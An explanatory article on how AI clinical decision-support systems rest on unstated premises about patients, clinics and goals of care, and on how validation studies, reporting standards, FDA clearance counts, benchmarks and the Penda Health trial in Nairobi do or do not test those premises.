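# Checking the Assumptions Behind AI Clinical Recommendations, and Who Should Do It

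## What does an AI recommendation take for granted?

An AI clinical decision-support system is software that uses a learned model to give a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation for a particular patient. These systems are now common in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict the course or risks of inpatients, 54% for clinical decision support and 41% to recommend treatments.

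Suppose a system of this kind advises an eye doctor that a woman with glaucoma can come back in six months. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually slowly, and drops that lower the pressure inside the eye can hold the damage back. For six months to be good advice, a number of things have to be true:

- She puts the drops in on most days, and will go on doing so.
- The pressure in her eye is a good enough guide to whether she is losing sight.
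- The patients behind the six-month figure resembled her in age and in the type and stage of their disease.
- The clinic will have a slot for her in six months, and she can get there.
- She would rather make fewer visits than catch a change as early as possible.

*LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, gives this example of an error that is hard to catch. A review in six months looks reasonable, but a patient who barely keeps up with her treatment may need to return in three months.

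Each item on the list is a premise, something that must be true of the patient, the clinic or the goal of care for the recommendation to apply, stated or not. A false premise is easy to miss because everything else can be correct. Six months is too long for her even if the system read the eye pressure and quoted the guideline correctly.

### Risk scores and written advice

The term "clinical decision support" covers many kinds of software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that some of them fall outside the legal definition of a medical device in the United States. The useful distinction for finding a recommendation's assumptions is between systems that return a number and systems that write text.

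A risk score takes recorded facts about a patient, such as age, laboratory values and earlier diagnoses, and returns a probability or a rank. Its developers fit a model to old records in which the outcome they train it to predict, called the label, is already known. The score becomes a recommendation only when a hospital attaches an action to a threshold, so the recommendation depends on assumptions in both the model and the action.

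A language model learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in response to what it is given. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, used in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. The clinician pressed a button in the electronic record and chose one of several preset instructions, such as a request for a full consultation or only a management plan. The software sent that instruction and the de-identified visit data to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its comments appeared in a text box, and the clinician could use or ignore them. Over three months, clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

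The developers of a risk score could in principle write down most of its assumptions, because they chose its inputs, population and label. A language model's answer rests on assumptions that nobody chose individually and that can change from one answer to the next.

### Three layers of premises

In *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning*, Kuo (2025) sorts premises into three layers that he thinks clinicians often fail to distinguish. Kuo, an ear, nose and throat specialist in Taipei, published the article in the *Archives of Otorhinolaryngology-Head & Neck Surgery* on December 31, 2025.

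A recommendation's contextual framing is the patient population, care setting and time horizon it assumes. Its value stance determines which outcome counts most when several are worth pursuing. Its implicit assumptions are default judgments about what causes what, whether the patient will follow the plan, whether the clinic can deliver it, and surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. In the glaucoma example, the woman's resemblance to earlier patients is part of the framing, and her wish for fewer visits is part of the value stance. The implicit assumptions are that she will use the drops, that the clinic will have a slot for her, and that eye pressure is a suitable surrogate endpoint.

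The value stance is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the word "better" can leave it unstated. A cancer treatment may be better at controlling the tumour, preserving the patient's voice, or freeing hospital beds. Kuo cites two operations for cancer of the lower throat with comparable survival, one of which saved the larynx in 92% of patients and the other in 71%. A system that counted only survival would rate them about the same.

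There is some direct evidence that language models favor certain values by default. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared four model families with and without a statement of what the patient wanted. Without that statement, the families leaned in different directions, and the lean varied with the area of medicine. Two hospitals that buy different models may therefore start from different ideas of what treatment is for. All four families shifted their recommendations when the prompt included the patient's values, but the written reasoning often mentioned those values without a proportionate change in the recommendation.

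The layers help sort assumptions, but they overlap. Measuring success by tumour shrinkage reflects a value stance if one thinks shrinkage matters in itself, but uses shrinkage as a surrogate endpoint if one thinks it predicts longer life. A follow-up interval depends on assumptions about both the time horizon and adherence. It matters little which layer an assumption is assigned to, as long as someone finds it.

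Finding premises is only one part of Kuo's framework, which has four:

- *Premise verification* means identifying the three layers and comparing them with the actual clinical situation before judging the conclusion.
- *Terminological precision* means tying words such as "recovery" or "improvement" to a measurable criterion.
- *Evidence appraisal* means tracing each claim to a source that exists and supports it.
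- *Causal analysis* means asking whether the proposed mechanism holds up against rival explanations.

Kuo wants clinicians to move back and forth between the parts, and to save the full treatment for high-stakes decisions.

The framework comes from a perspective article by one author in one specialty, and many of its clinical examples come from Kuo's own research. The article reports no trial in which clinicians used the framework, so it doesn't show how many wrong premises they would catch or how long the work would take. In the reviewers' comments, which the journal printed alongside the article, one reviewer called the four-stage process very time-consuming for a busy clinic. The other thought that Kuo had underestimated automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little scrutiny. Kuo responded by adding the lighter route for low-risk tasks and a required search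 for alternative conclusions. These changes are sensible but also untested. The layers are useful as a vocabulary, but it is still unknown whether the framework works as a safety measure.

### How premises get into a system

Many of the assumptions behind an AI recommendation come from gaps in the patient's record. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared audio recordings of 49 visits in the US veterans' health system with the notes clinicians wrote afterwards. The notes matched what was said in 31 of the 49 visits for issues the patient had raised, and in 21 for issues the clinician had raised. Most notes left something out. A model that reads only the note must either treat the missing facts as unremarkable or guess them. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who tried out a language model found that its errors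 included assuming a patient's gender when the case did not state it.

Gaps in the record also make it hard to count how often a recommendation doesn't fit the patient. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians reviewed 1,469 of the tool's responses and judged only seven a poor fit for the patient's social or economic circumstances. This low count is less reassuring than it looks, because in 1,153 of the cases the reviewers found no constraint described that called for adapted advice. Some of those patients surely had no relevant constraint, but others may have had one that nobody wrote down, and a reviewer working from the record cannot tell which.

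An AI recommendation can also assume that the patient resembles the people in the training data. The same reviewers noticed that the tool had flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, which lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where thinner air lowers normal readings. Agweyu and colleagues count this as a hallucination, in the same category as misread abbreviations, but it looks more like a wrong premise. The tool most likely applied a normal range that fits people who live near sea level. Using the reading at all assumes that the oximeter is accurate for the patient, and oximeters are not equally accurate on all skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives them as an example of a device that introduces systematic racial bias into health records.

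With risk scores, the choice of label, meaning the outcome the score is trained to predict, can matter more than anything else. The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The limited places were meant for the patients with the greatest medical need, but need is hard to measure, so the score predicted future medical spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients who were equally ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes this gap to unequal access to care, because white patients were more likely to seek treatment and so had higher costs at the same level of illness.

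*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the models predicted costs equally well for both groups, so comparing the predictions with actual spending would have revealed nothing wrong. The false assumption was that spending measures need, which spending data cannot test. The finding is limited to one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

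Language models take on the premises of the texts they learn from. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, tabulated the training data of recent medical models. Only the smaller models, which learn from sequences of events in health records and don't handle language, had trained on real patients' treatments paired with the patients' later outcomes. The language models learn about treatment mainly from publications, guidelines and similar documents.

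A guideline has to be simple enough for people to write and follow, so it leaves a lot out. Guidelines typically offer no alternative for a patient who does not take the medicines, and they tend to assume that a symptom comes from a disease. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate the possible consequences with a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and a history of missed medication. When they put the case to OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and other authoritative sources, it advised a higher dose of her diuretic and two additional kinds of drug. But the swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, another of her heart medicines, so her physician had replaced the diltiazem, lowered the diuretic dose, and switched a third drug to a once-daily form to reduce the number of pills she took. This single case, picked to make a point, shows that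 the failure can happen but not how often it does.

A recommendation based on a drug label can make a different assumption, that the label covers everything known about the drug. Labels exist to limit what manufacturers may claim in their marketing, and they do not discuss off-label use, which makes up 30 to 80% of all prescribing in some fields. Kaul and Khurshid gave Google's Gemini the label for ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and asked it to check the answer to a question about a real patient whose pancreatitis had cleared up on that drug. Gemini approved the answer "ineffective". With the published case report attached, it chose the correct answer, "effective, with low certainty". To test whether the report had swayed it, Kaul and Khurshid then invented a patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, and Gemini correctly said that the drug would not help. Its reasoning was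 sound in all three runs, but its first answer was wrong because it had to treat the label as everything known about the drug.

### Contextual error, in clinicians and in AI

Before language models, medicine already called some of these failures contextual errors, which *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* defines as decision errors that occur "because of inattention to patient context". The idea comes from the physician Saul Weiner and his colleagues, who split clinical decision-making into two skills. Biomedical decision-making classifies the patient's condition and its management, while contextual decision-making fits the plan to the patient's social and financial situation and their mental and physical functioning. For example, if a diabetic patient's glucose is rising, a clinician might change the treatment based on knowledge of diabetes, but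 one who asks about the patient's circumstances may discover that their caregiver has fallen ill. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues later ran a randomized trial of whether decision-support software affects how well clinicians take such context into account (*Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, 2022).

Context in this sense differs from preference, though doctors, including the Dutch specialists interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success*, find the two hard to separate. For example, a patient who skips chemotherapy because nobody can drive her needs transport, but one who skips it because she would rather feel well this summer may need a different plan.

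In AI research the term has a similar meaning. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses it for outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. The final version of that preprint appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. Both uses describe a plan that is sound in general but wrong for this patient because it ignores her circumstances or the place where she receives care. Weiner's clinician failed to pay attention to something that a question would have brought out, whereas Li and colleagues blame the way developers build models. A model trained on one hospital, region or population often does worse in another, and many models are trained on general medical literature, benchmark questions or narrow tasks, which do not capture the complexity of real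 care.

They argue that the usual fixes do not scale. Writing a good prompt takes clinical knowledge and time, and an emergency department is short of time. Retrieval, in which the software looks up documents before it answers, helps only if the document collection covers the context in question. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples from the new setting, needs curated data for each setting and can make the model worse at other tasks.

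They propose context switching, in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, the population, the available data and local practice while it is working on a case, without retraining. A model trained on adult heart patients would detect that a patient was a child and adjust its reasoning accordingly. This would require training data that carry signals about context, model designs that detect a change of context and respond to it, and evaluations that deliberately vary the context. Like Kuo's article, this paper is a perspective. It sets out a research programme and reports no experiment in which context switching reduced errors.

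One of its own examples is a patient who arrives at the emergency department with severe symptoms, having never followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist. Reminding the patient to book the appointment is the contextual error, since the patient may live far from the clinic, lack childcare or be unable to take time off work. The paper's preferred response is a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. But that plan also assumes that the patient has a working device and is willing to use it, and it doesn't address how the patient will get to the oncologist. A model can adapt only to the information it receives, and unless someone, or the system itself, asks why the appointment never happened, the record will show a missed referral without a reason.

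## How does a premise check differ from ordinary validation?

The usual evidence that an AI clinical decision-support system works is a validation study, which measures how well the system's outputs agree with reference answers or outcomes on a set of cases. These cases mostly come from the same kind of records that list a missed referral without the reason for it. A system can therefore score well on the recorded cases even if its recommendations depend on a false assumption about the patients.

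### What validation measures

Statisticians have worked out the stages of validation most fully for risk scores. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual order as development and internal validation, then external validation, then a study of whether using the model improves patients' health, and finally routine use.

Discrimination and calibration matter most in the early stages. Discrimination is how well the score separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. It is usually measured by the c statistic, the chance that a random patient with the outcome scored higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A score that reported half of each patient's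 true risk would rank patients correctly but be very poorly calibrated.

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) evaluate a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. Its developers fitted it to 2,188 patients, and Riley and colleagues then applied it to 38,642 others. The c statistic was 0.81. Predicted and observed risks matched well up to about 15%, but above 20% the model predicted too many deaths. This overprediction would hardly matter to a hospital that only wanted to rank its patients by risk, but a hospital that reserved a treatment for patients whose predicted risk was above 30% would give it to some whose real risk was lower.

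Internal validation estimates how the model performs in the population that supplied its development data. It is necessary because a model also fits chance patterns in those data, so its score on them tends to be too high. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* by repeatedly fitting models to samples of different sizes from a large trauma trial. A model fitted to all the data had a c statistic of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples, and scored on those same samples, had c statistics ranging from 0.7 to just under 1. Researchers correct for this optimism by holding out parts of the data in turn (cross-validation) or by redrawing many samples from it (bootstrapping).

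External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to patients whose data were not used to build it. The study tests reproducibility if these patients resemble the original ones, and transportability if researchers deliberately choose a different group, such as children for a model built on adults. Performance often drops. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* cites a system for detecting cancer of the larynx whose accuracy fell from 92.8% in internal testing to 85.8% in external validation. Epic's sepsis score is a better-known case.

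For a model that is supposed to direct decisions, Riley and colleagues also recommend measuring clinical usefulness, for example as net benefit. With *n* patients and a threshold risk *p* above which the clinician acts, the formula is:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At a threshold of 20%, the last factor in the formula is 0.25, so four unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment. Choosing the threshold is a value judgment, and applying the formula doesn't test that judgment.

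In a prospective trial, researchers give the system to some clinicians or clinics and not to others, follow the patients, and compare their outcomes. This is the first stage at which anyone observes the consequences of the advice.

### What validation holds fixed

Before the calculations can start, someone has to settle the question, the label, the time horizon and the action that should follow. In a validation study of the glaucoma system, for example, researchers would give it a few hundred records, ask for a follow-up interval for each, and compare its answers with those of a panel of specialists. The question is when the patient should return, not whether she should switch treatment. The label is the panel's answer, and the horizon is however long the panel had in mind when it called a patient stable. The action is that she keeps using her drops and returns on the scheduled day. The study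 can produce an accuracy figure even if none of these assumptions is true.

Researchers can vary some of these choices. Collins and colleagues mention testing a model built for a one-year outcome against what happened after two years, but someone would first have to suspect that the one-year horizon is a problem.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe two ways the setup can go wrong. One is that studies commonly treat a laboratory result as available as soon as a nurse takes the sample, although it only arrives with the laboratory's report. The model does fine on stored records, where both moments are in the past, but at the bedside the result isn't available yet.

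The other example concerns the question put to the model. One patient is recovering and another is getting worse, but at some moment their readings are identical. A model given only the readings from that moment has to make the same prediction for both, although one is ready for discharge and the other will soon need critical care. Asking for a prediction from a single moment assumes that the patient's current state is enough to predict what happens next.

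### How a false premise disappears into an average

An invented example shows how much a premise can matter. Suppose the glaucoma system's advice is right for 95% of patients who use their drops and 40% of those who don't. Suppose also that 2% of patients in the test set don't use their drops, compared with 30% in the clinic that buys the system.

- Accuracy in the test set: 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%
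- Accuracy in the clinic: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5%

The software and its accuracy within each group are the same in the test set and the clinic, and only the mix of patients differs. Per 1,000 patients, 12 of the 61 errors in the test set come from the false premise, compared with 180 of the 215 errors in the clinic. A developer who reviewed the test errors one by one would have little reason to single out unused drops, even though they account for more than four in five errors in the clinic.

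An external validation in the clinic would find the 78.5% accuracy if the reference answers took the drops into account. It would not show why accuracy fell unless the researchers had recorded who used their drops. They could then report the two groups separately and reweight the results to match another clinic, a technique that Sperrin and colleagues recommend. Reweighting from the original test set would be unreliable, though. Among 1,000 patients, only 20 don't use their drops, and 8 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 20% to about 60%.

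Once a patient says she stopped using the drops in March, the relevant accuracy for her doctor is 40%, rather than either overall figure. By asking her one question, the doctor has learned more about this piece of advice than he or she would from a larger validation study.

### When the reference answers share the premise

So far the reference answers have been correct. Suppose instead that the panel's specialists write them from the same records the system uses, which don't mention whether anyone uses the drops, and assume, as the system does, that everyone does. The system's advice then matches the panel's in about 95% of cases, so its measured accuracy in the clinic is about 95%, but the advice is right for only 78.5% of patients.

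The usual remedies for a weak validation don't help here. The study already takes place in the right clinic with the right patients, and enrolling more of them would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

Something like this is probably common because, as Sokol and colleagues point out, developers mostly train predictive models to mimic human decisions, which are easy to collect and score against. Their main example is sepsis in children, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The current criteria require organ dysfunction and a confirmed or suspected infection, and "suspected" in practice means a physician ordered a test for microbes. Physicians order too many of these tests. A model trained on this label will partly learn which children get tested, and a validation study that uses the same label will count those predictions as correct.

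The score that predicted medical spending instead of medical need had the same fault. Finding a shared premise requires evidence that doesn't depend on it. For the glaucoma patients, that evidence could be pharmacy refill records, a conversation with them, or a measurement of their vision loss some years later. An outcome such as vision loss is a better safeguard than an expert's opinion because it doesn't depend on what the expert believed about the drops. Written advice rarely comes with such an outcome, so evaluators tend to rely on guidelines and expert judgment. The risk of missing a shared premise is greatest in those cases.

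### The two compared

| | Validation | Premise check |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | Agreement between the system's outputs and reference answers or outcomes | The conditions that must be true for a recommendation to apply |
| Unit | A population | An individual patient in a particular clinic |
| Evidence needed | Many cases with inputs and known answers | Facts about this patient, this clinic and the goal of care |
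| Who holds it | Developers, researchers, hospitals with enough data | The patient, the family, the treating clinician, clinic staff |
| What a failure means | The system performs too poorly in that population | The usual grounds for trusting this recommendation are missing |

The last row needs a qualification, because a failed check doesn't prove the recommendation wrong. In the invented example, 40% of the advice is right even where the premise fails. After a failed check, though, the clinician can no longer rely on the 95% figure and needs another reason to follow the advice.

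A premise check and validation cannot replace each other. Even if a patient satisfies every premise that anyone can think of, the system may still perform poorly, and only validation would show that.

### Is this a new name for old ideas?

A statistician could fairly object that most of this already has a name. External validity means that a study's findings hold beyond the people in it, and transportability means that they hold in a particular different population. Sperrin and colleagues introduced the term "targeted validation" for deciding first where and for whom a model will be used, then validating it on data that match. They insist that a model should be called "valid" only for the populations and settings in which someone has tested it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* goes further, arguing that validation is never finished because patients and measurement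 methods vary between places and change over time.

Sperrin and colleagues illustrate the idea with T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and validated it in others nearby, which is good evidence for Manchester. A London hospital would need its own validation. A later study in Australia and New Zealand, however large, adds little evidence for either city. Where local data don't exist, Sperrin and colleagues call this a "validation gap" and recommend describing how the two populations differ and stating the assumptions under which the results would carry over. This is effectively a premise check of a population.

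Intended use specifies when a prediction is made, in whom and for what purpose. It covers more of what a premise check examines, including part of the recommended action. Indirectness covers still more. The concept comes from GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. Reviewers using GRADE lower their confidence in the evidence when the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question at hand. For example, a surrogate endpoint such as eye pressure counts as indirect evidence about sight.

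None of these methods covers the individual patient. The woman who has stopped using her drops may belong to exactly the population in which the hospital validated the system, but the hospital can't validate it for her alone because, as Riley and colleagues note, nobody can observe an individual's probability of an event, only whether it happened. Often, no dataset records the deciding facts either, such as whether she has a lift to the clinic or what she wants from treatment. And no study can settle the premises of written advice in advance, since they differ from one answer to the next.

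The objection is therefore mostly right about risk scores and populations. A hospital that carried out a targeted validation and wrote down its assumptions would already have done a good part of a premise check. Checking the assumptions for an individual patient is not new either, since it is close to what Weiner called contextual decision-making. "Premise check" is still useful as a separate term because validation studies don't include this individual check, which happens at a different time, with the patient in the room.

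### Why a trial doesn't identify the false premise

A prospective trial in the intended clinic tests the premises under real conditions, but it tests them all together. Suppose the system's advice is right 90% of the time, clinicians act on it 70% of the time, the clinic can deliver what they order 80% of the time, and patients follow through 60% of the time. If these are independent, about 30% of patients (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) complete the right plan. A trial that compared only health outcomes might find a small benefit or none. The result would look the same if the clinic could deliver only 60% of the time and patients followed through 80% of the time, although the first case calls for help with the medicines and the second for more appointments.

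A good result can also mislead. If most patients benefit but the minority for whom a premise is false are harmed, the average may still favour the system.

Unlike a checklist, a trial also tests the premises nobody thought to write down. To find out which premise failed, researchers have to record what the system advised, what the clinician did and why, what the clinic delivered, and what the patient did. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, argues that studies should document from the start how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations, without waiting until the model has proved accurate.

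### What reporting and appraisal standards require

Several standards already require researchers to disclose some of these assumptions. For risk models, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item reporting checklist. Researchers who follow it describe the target population and the model's purpose in the care pathway, define the outcome and time horizon, and explain why they chose that outcome. They also report the treatments patients received, any differences between the development and evaluation data, and what to do when an input is missing or of poor quality. A reader can find many of a risk score's premises in such a report. But TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and a report that discloses a poor choice of label can still comply fully.

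*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the choice, designed for anyone appraising a model, including clinicians deciding whether to use one. It has 34 questions about how the developers built and evaluated the model. One is whether the inputs would be available at the time of use, which would catch the laboratory results that arrive too early. Assessors also rate whether the participants, inputs and outcome match their own intended use. A model can therefore rate well on quality for its developers' purpose but still be a poor fit for a hospital's. This is the closest any of the three standards comes to a premise check, but it covers only the prediction. PROBAST+AI has no question about whether patients will follow the treatment that a high score triggers, or whether the clinic can provide it.

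DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies of AI systems in live clinical use. Researchers who follow it describe the intended users and patients, the care pathway, and who made the final decision. They also report how often users disagreed with the system and why. This could reveal false premises, because a clinician may well override advice for a reason that isn't in the record. The checklist's item on adherence covers whether clinicians used the system as intended, not whether patients took their medicine.

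The goal of care gets even less attention. None of the three checklists has an item on which outcomes a system favours when a patient's wishes are unknown. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* describes a proposal to report this in "Values In the Model" labels, based on nutrition labels, but nobody yet has the data to fill them in for more than a handful of cases.

Researchers also leave out much of what the standards already cover. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, scored 19 early clinical studies of glaucoma systems against DECIDE-AI. The studies reported 84.7% of the generic items, such as objectives and funding, but only 30.3% of the items specific to AI, and none of them cited the guideline. The comparison is partly unfair, because the review covers studies from January 2020 onwards and DECIDE-AI appeared only in May 2022. Even so,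 readers of those studies would often have had trouble finding out what the systems assumed.

The standards also don't guarantee that anyone with clinical experience looks for the premises. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising these systems. Nine made no recommendation about involving practitioners, and none of the reporting guidelines required expert clinical input. No framework suggested involving practitioners in preparing the data, which is when a clinician could point out that a test order doesn't mean the patient has an infection.

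## Are these systems tested under real clinical conditions?

Public records show no test under real clinical conditions for most of these systems. In the most complete recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

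| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved by FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

An outcome counted as patient-centred if it was the trial's main endpoint and concerned something like survival, serious illness, quality of life or daily functioning. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured accuracy or a surrogate endpoint, and three measured effects on workflow.

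### How far to trust the count

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't require a new trial. The FDA posts a summary of each clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues used software to collect from these summaries every link to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public trial registry, then looked for publications matching those trials. They also searched the medical literature for device names alongside words such as "mortality".

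This method misses some trials. A summary written at clearance is unlikely to link to a trial that starts later, some summaries were not available in full, and the team did not search systematically for unregistered studies. The method may also overcount slightly, because the team's table classifies four of the 34 trials as retrospective.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 536 papers published in 2025 that reported prospective trials of AI for medical imaging, up from 417 the year before. But Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial. Both figures can be right, since many of the papers may concern research models that are not for sale, and one trial can produce several papers. Live testing of imaging AI is therefore more common than the figure of 34 suggests, but a hospital looking up a particular product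 will seldom find a trial of it in the FDA summary.

Manufacturers also reported few clinical trials to FDA. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by 2023. Manufacturers had described a study for 368 of them, and six of those studies were randomized trials. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had an analysis of past cases, and 22.8% had no clinical testing.

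These counts are weak evidence about systems that advise clinicians. More than three-quarters of the 1,357 devices are for radiology, where software often marks or measures something in an image and the doctor decides what to do next. Only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment. Most of the trials were also small (nine enrolled fewer than 100 people), and almost all excluded children.

The list also omits advisory systems that don't legally count as devices. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that the language-model tool in the Nairobi clinics was outside its remit. Some risk scores have evidence from live use. Stanford HAI mentions two sepsis prediction systems with reported reductions in deaths after large deployments in 2025. Evidence on language models has to come from the research literature.

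### How researchers test language models

Most of that research takes place away from patients. *The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 report by a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers, reviews the most influential studies of the previous year. Handler (2026) summarizes the report in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, written for Stanford's Department of Medicine. Of the more than 500 medical AI studies covered by one review in the report, nearly half used medical exam-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients.

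Exam questions don't test most of the assumptions that matter in a clinic, because the question writer has already chosen the relevant facts, made sure they are true and placed the right answer among the options. In one experiment, researchers removed the last of these guarantees by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", while keeping the medical reasoning the same. Accuracy fell sharply in leading models, in some cases by more than a third.

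That result suggests that the models had partly relied on recognizing a familiar answer. It isn't proof, because these questions are also harder for people, who have to rule out every other option before choosing. But a patient's problem doesn't come with a list of options, so the original scores probably overstated how well the models would do in practice.

Models also performed worse when researchers gave them incomplete cases that required them to ask follow-up questions and revise their conclusions as new details emerged. On tests of reasoning under uncertainty, they performed more like medical students than experienced physicians, and tended to commit to one answer even when the case was ambiguous. Handler adds that newer models have replaced many of those in the report. The newer models' performance may drop less under these conditions, but exam questions still wouldn't show whether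 it does.

Tests can also put the physicians used for comparison in unrealistic conditions. Stanford HAI reports that a Microsoft system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for 21 physicians. The physicians worked without their usual tools, so the gap is weak evidence of how the system compares with a doctor in an ordinary clinic.

### The premises of one benchmark

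Researchers have begun to replace multiple-choice questions with tests in which the model or doctor writes a full plan. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. The team, mostly from Google, started with 436 articles from *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work on diagnosing and treating particular conditions. Google's Gemini turned each article into a set of criteria and a branching tree of treatment decisions. It then invented patients to fit the branches, which produced a core set of 3,200 cases.

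Another version of Gemini graded the plans on a four-point scale. A plan got the top score if it matched the recommendation or offered an acceptable alternative, and "guideline adherence" is the share of plans with that score. Physicians also graded 200 AI-written plans, and their grades matched the software's 89% of the time.

The team also built cases to test whether a model's advice fits the country and the current evidence. On paired cases where American and international guidance differed, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American version. Some models used British terms such as "999 transfer" but still applied thresholds more typical of the United States. When the researchers gave the models an outdated guideline, adherence was lower than with no guideline. This kind of test is useful because it deliberately changes a premise and measures the effect.

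The study's results with human doctors are harder to interpret. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases, one physician per case, then read an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The score improved in 51 cases and fell in six.

More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, outside these doctors' usual work, which partly explains the low starting score. Another likely reason is that doctors leave things out deliberately. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that physicians under pressure of time and money focus on the next useful step, spread tests over several visits and ration referrals. A language model works without these constraints and can list every test and consultation in the textbook. The scoring penalizes omissions more heavily than extra tests, so it favours longer lists.

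Suppose a patient complains of tiredness. Her doctor orders two blood tests and plans to see her again in a fortnight, while the AI suggests eight tests and a referral. If the reference criteria include all eight tests, the doctor has omitted six. The doctor's plan may still be better, provided the patient comes back and the delay is safe. If the patient is unlikely to return, doing more tests at once could be wiser. The grader can't distinguish these situations, because the invented case includes no information about whether she will return.

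Nobody measured how many of the omissions were deliberate, so there is no way to tell how much of the 19.5-point gain reflects better care rather than fuller writing. Some of the gain may come from physicians taking a second look at their plans, since no group revised theirs without AI. Gemini also wrote the cases, gave the advice and graded the results, which may favour plans written in its own style. The study does show that AI can remind doctors of recommended steps in unfamiliar fields, with adherence in specialist cases doubling from 30.2% to 60.4%. Finding out whether patients would benefit from those steps would require testing in a working clinic.

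### The Penda Health study in Nairobi

Penda Health runs the Kenyan clinics that used the GPT-4o tool in 2024. In January 2025 it introduced a new version, AI Consult, that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

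*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the rollout in 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool, AI Consult. Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, the 106 clinicians handled 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

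OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors work there. The blinding limits how much this could have influenced individual ratings, but the company that sells the model still helped choose what to measure.

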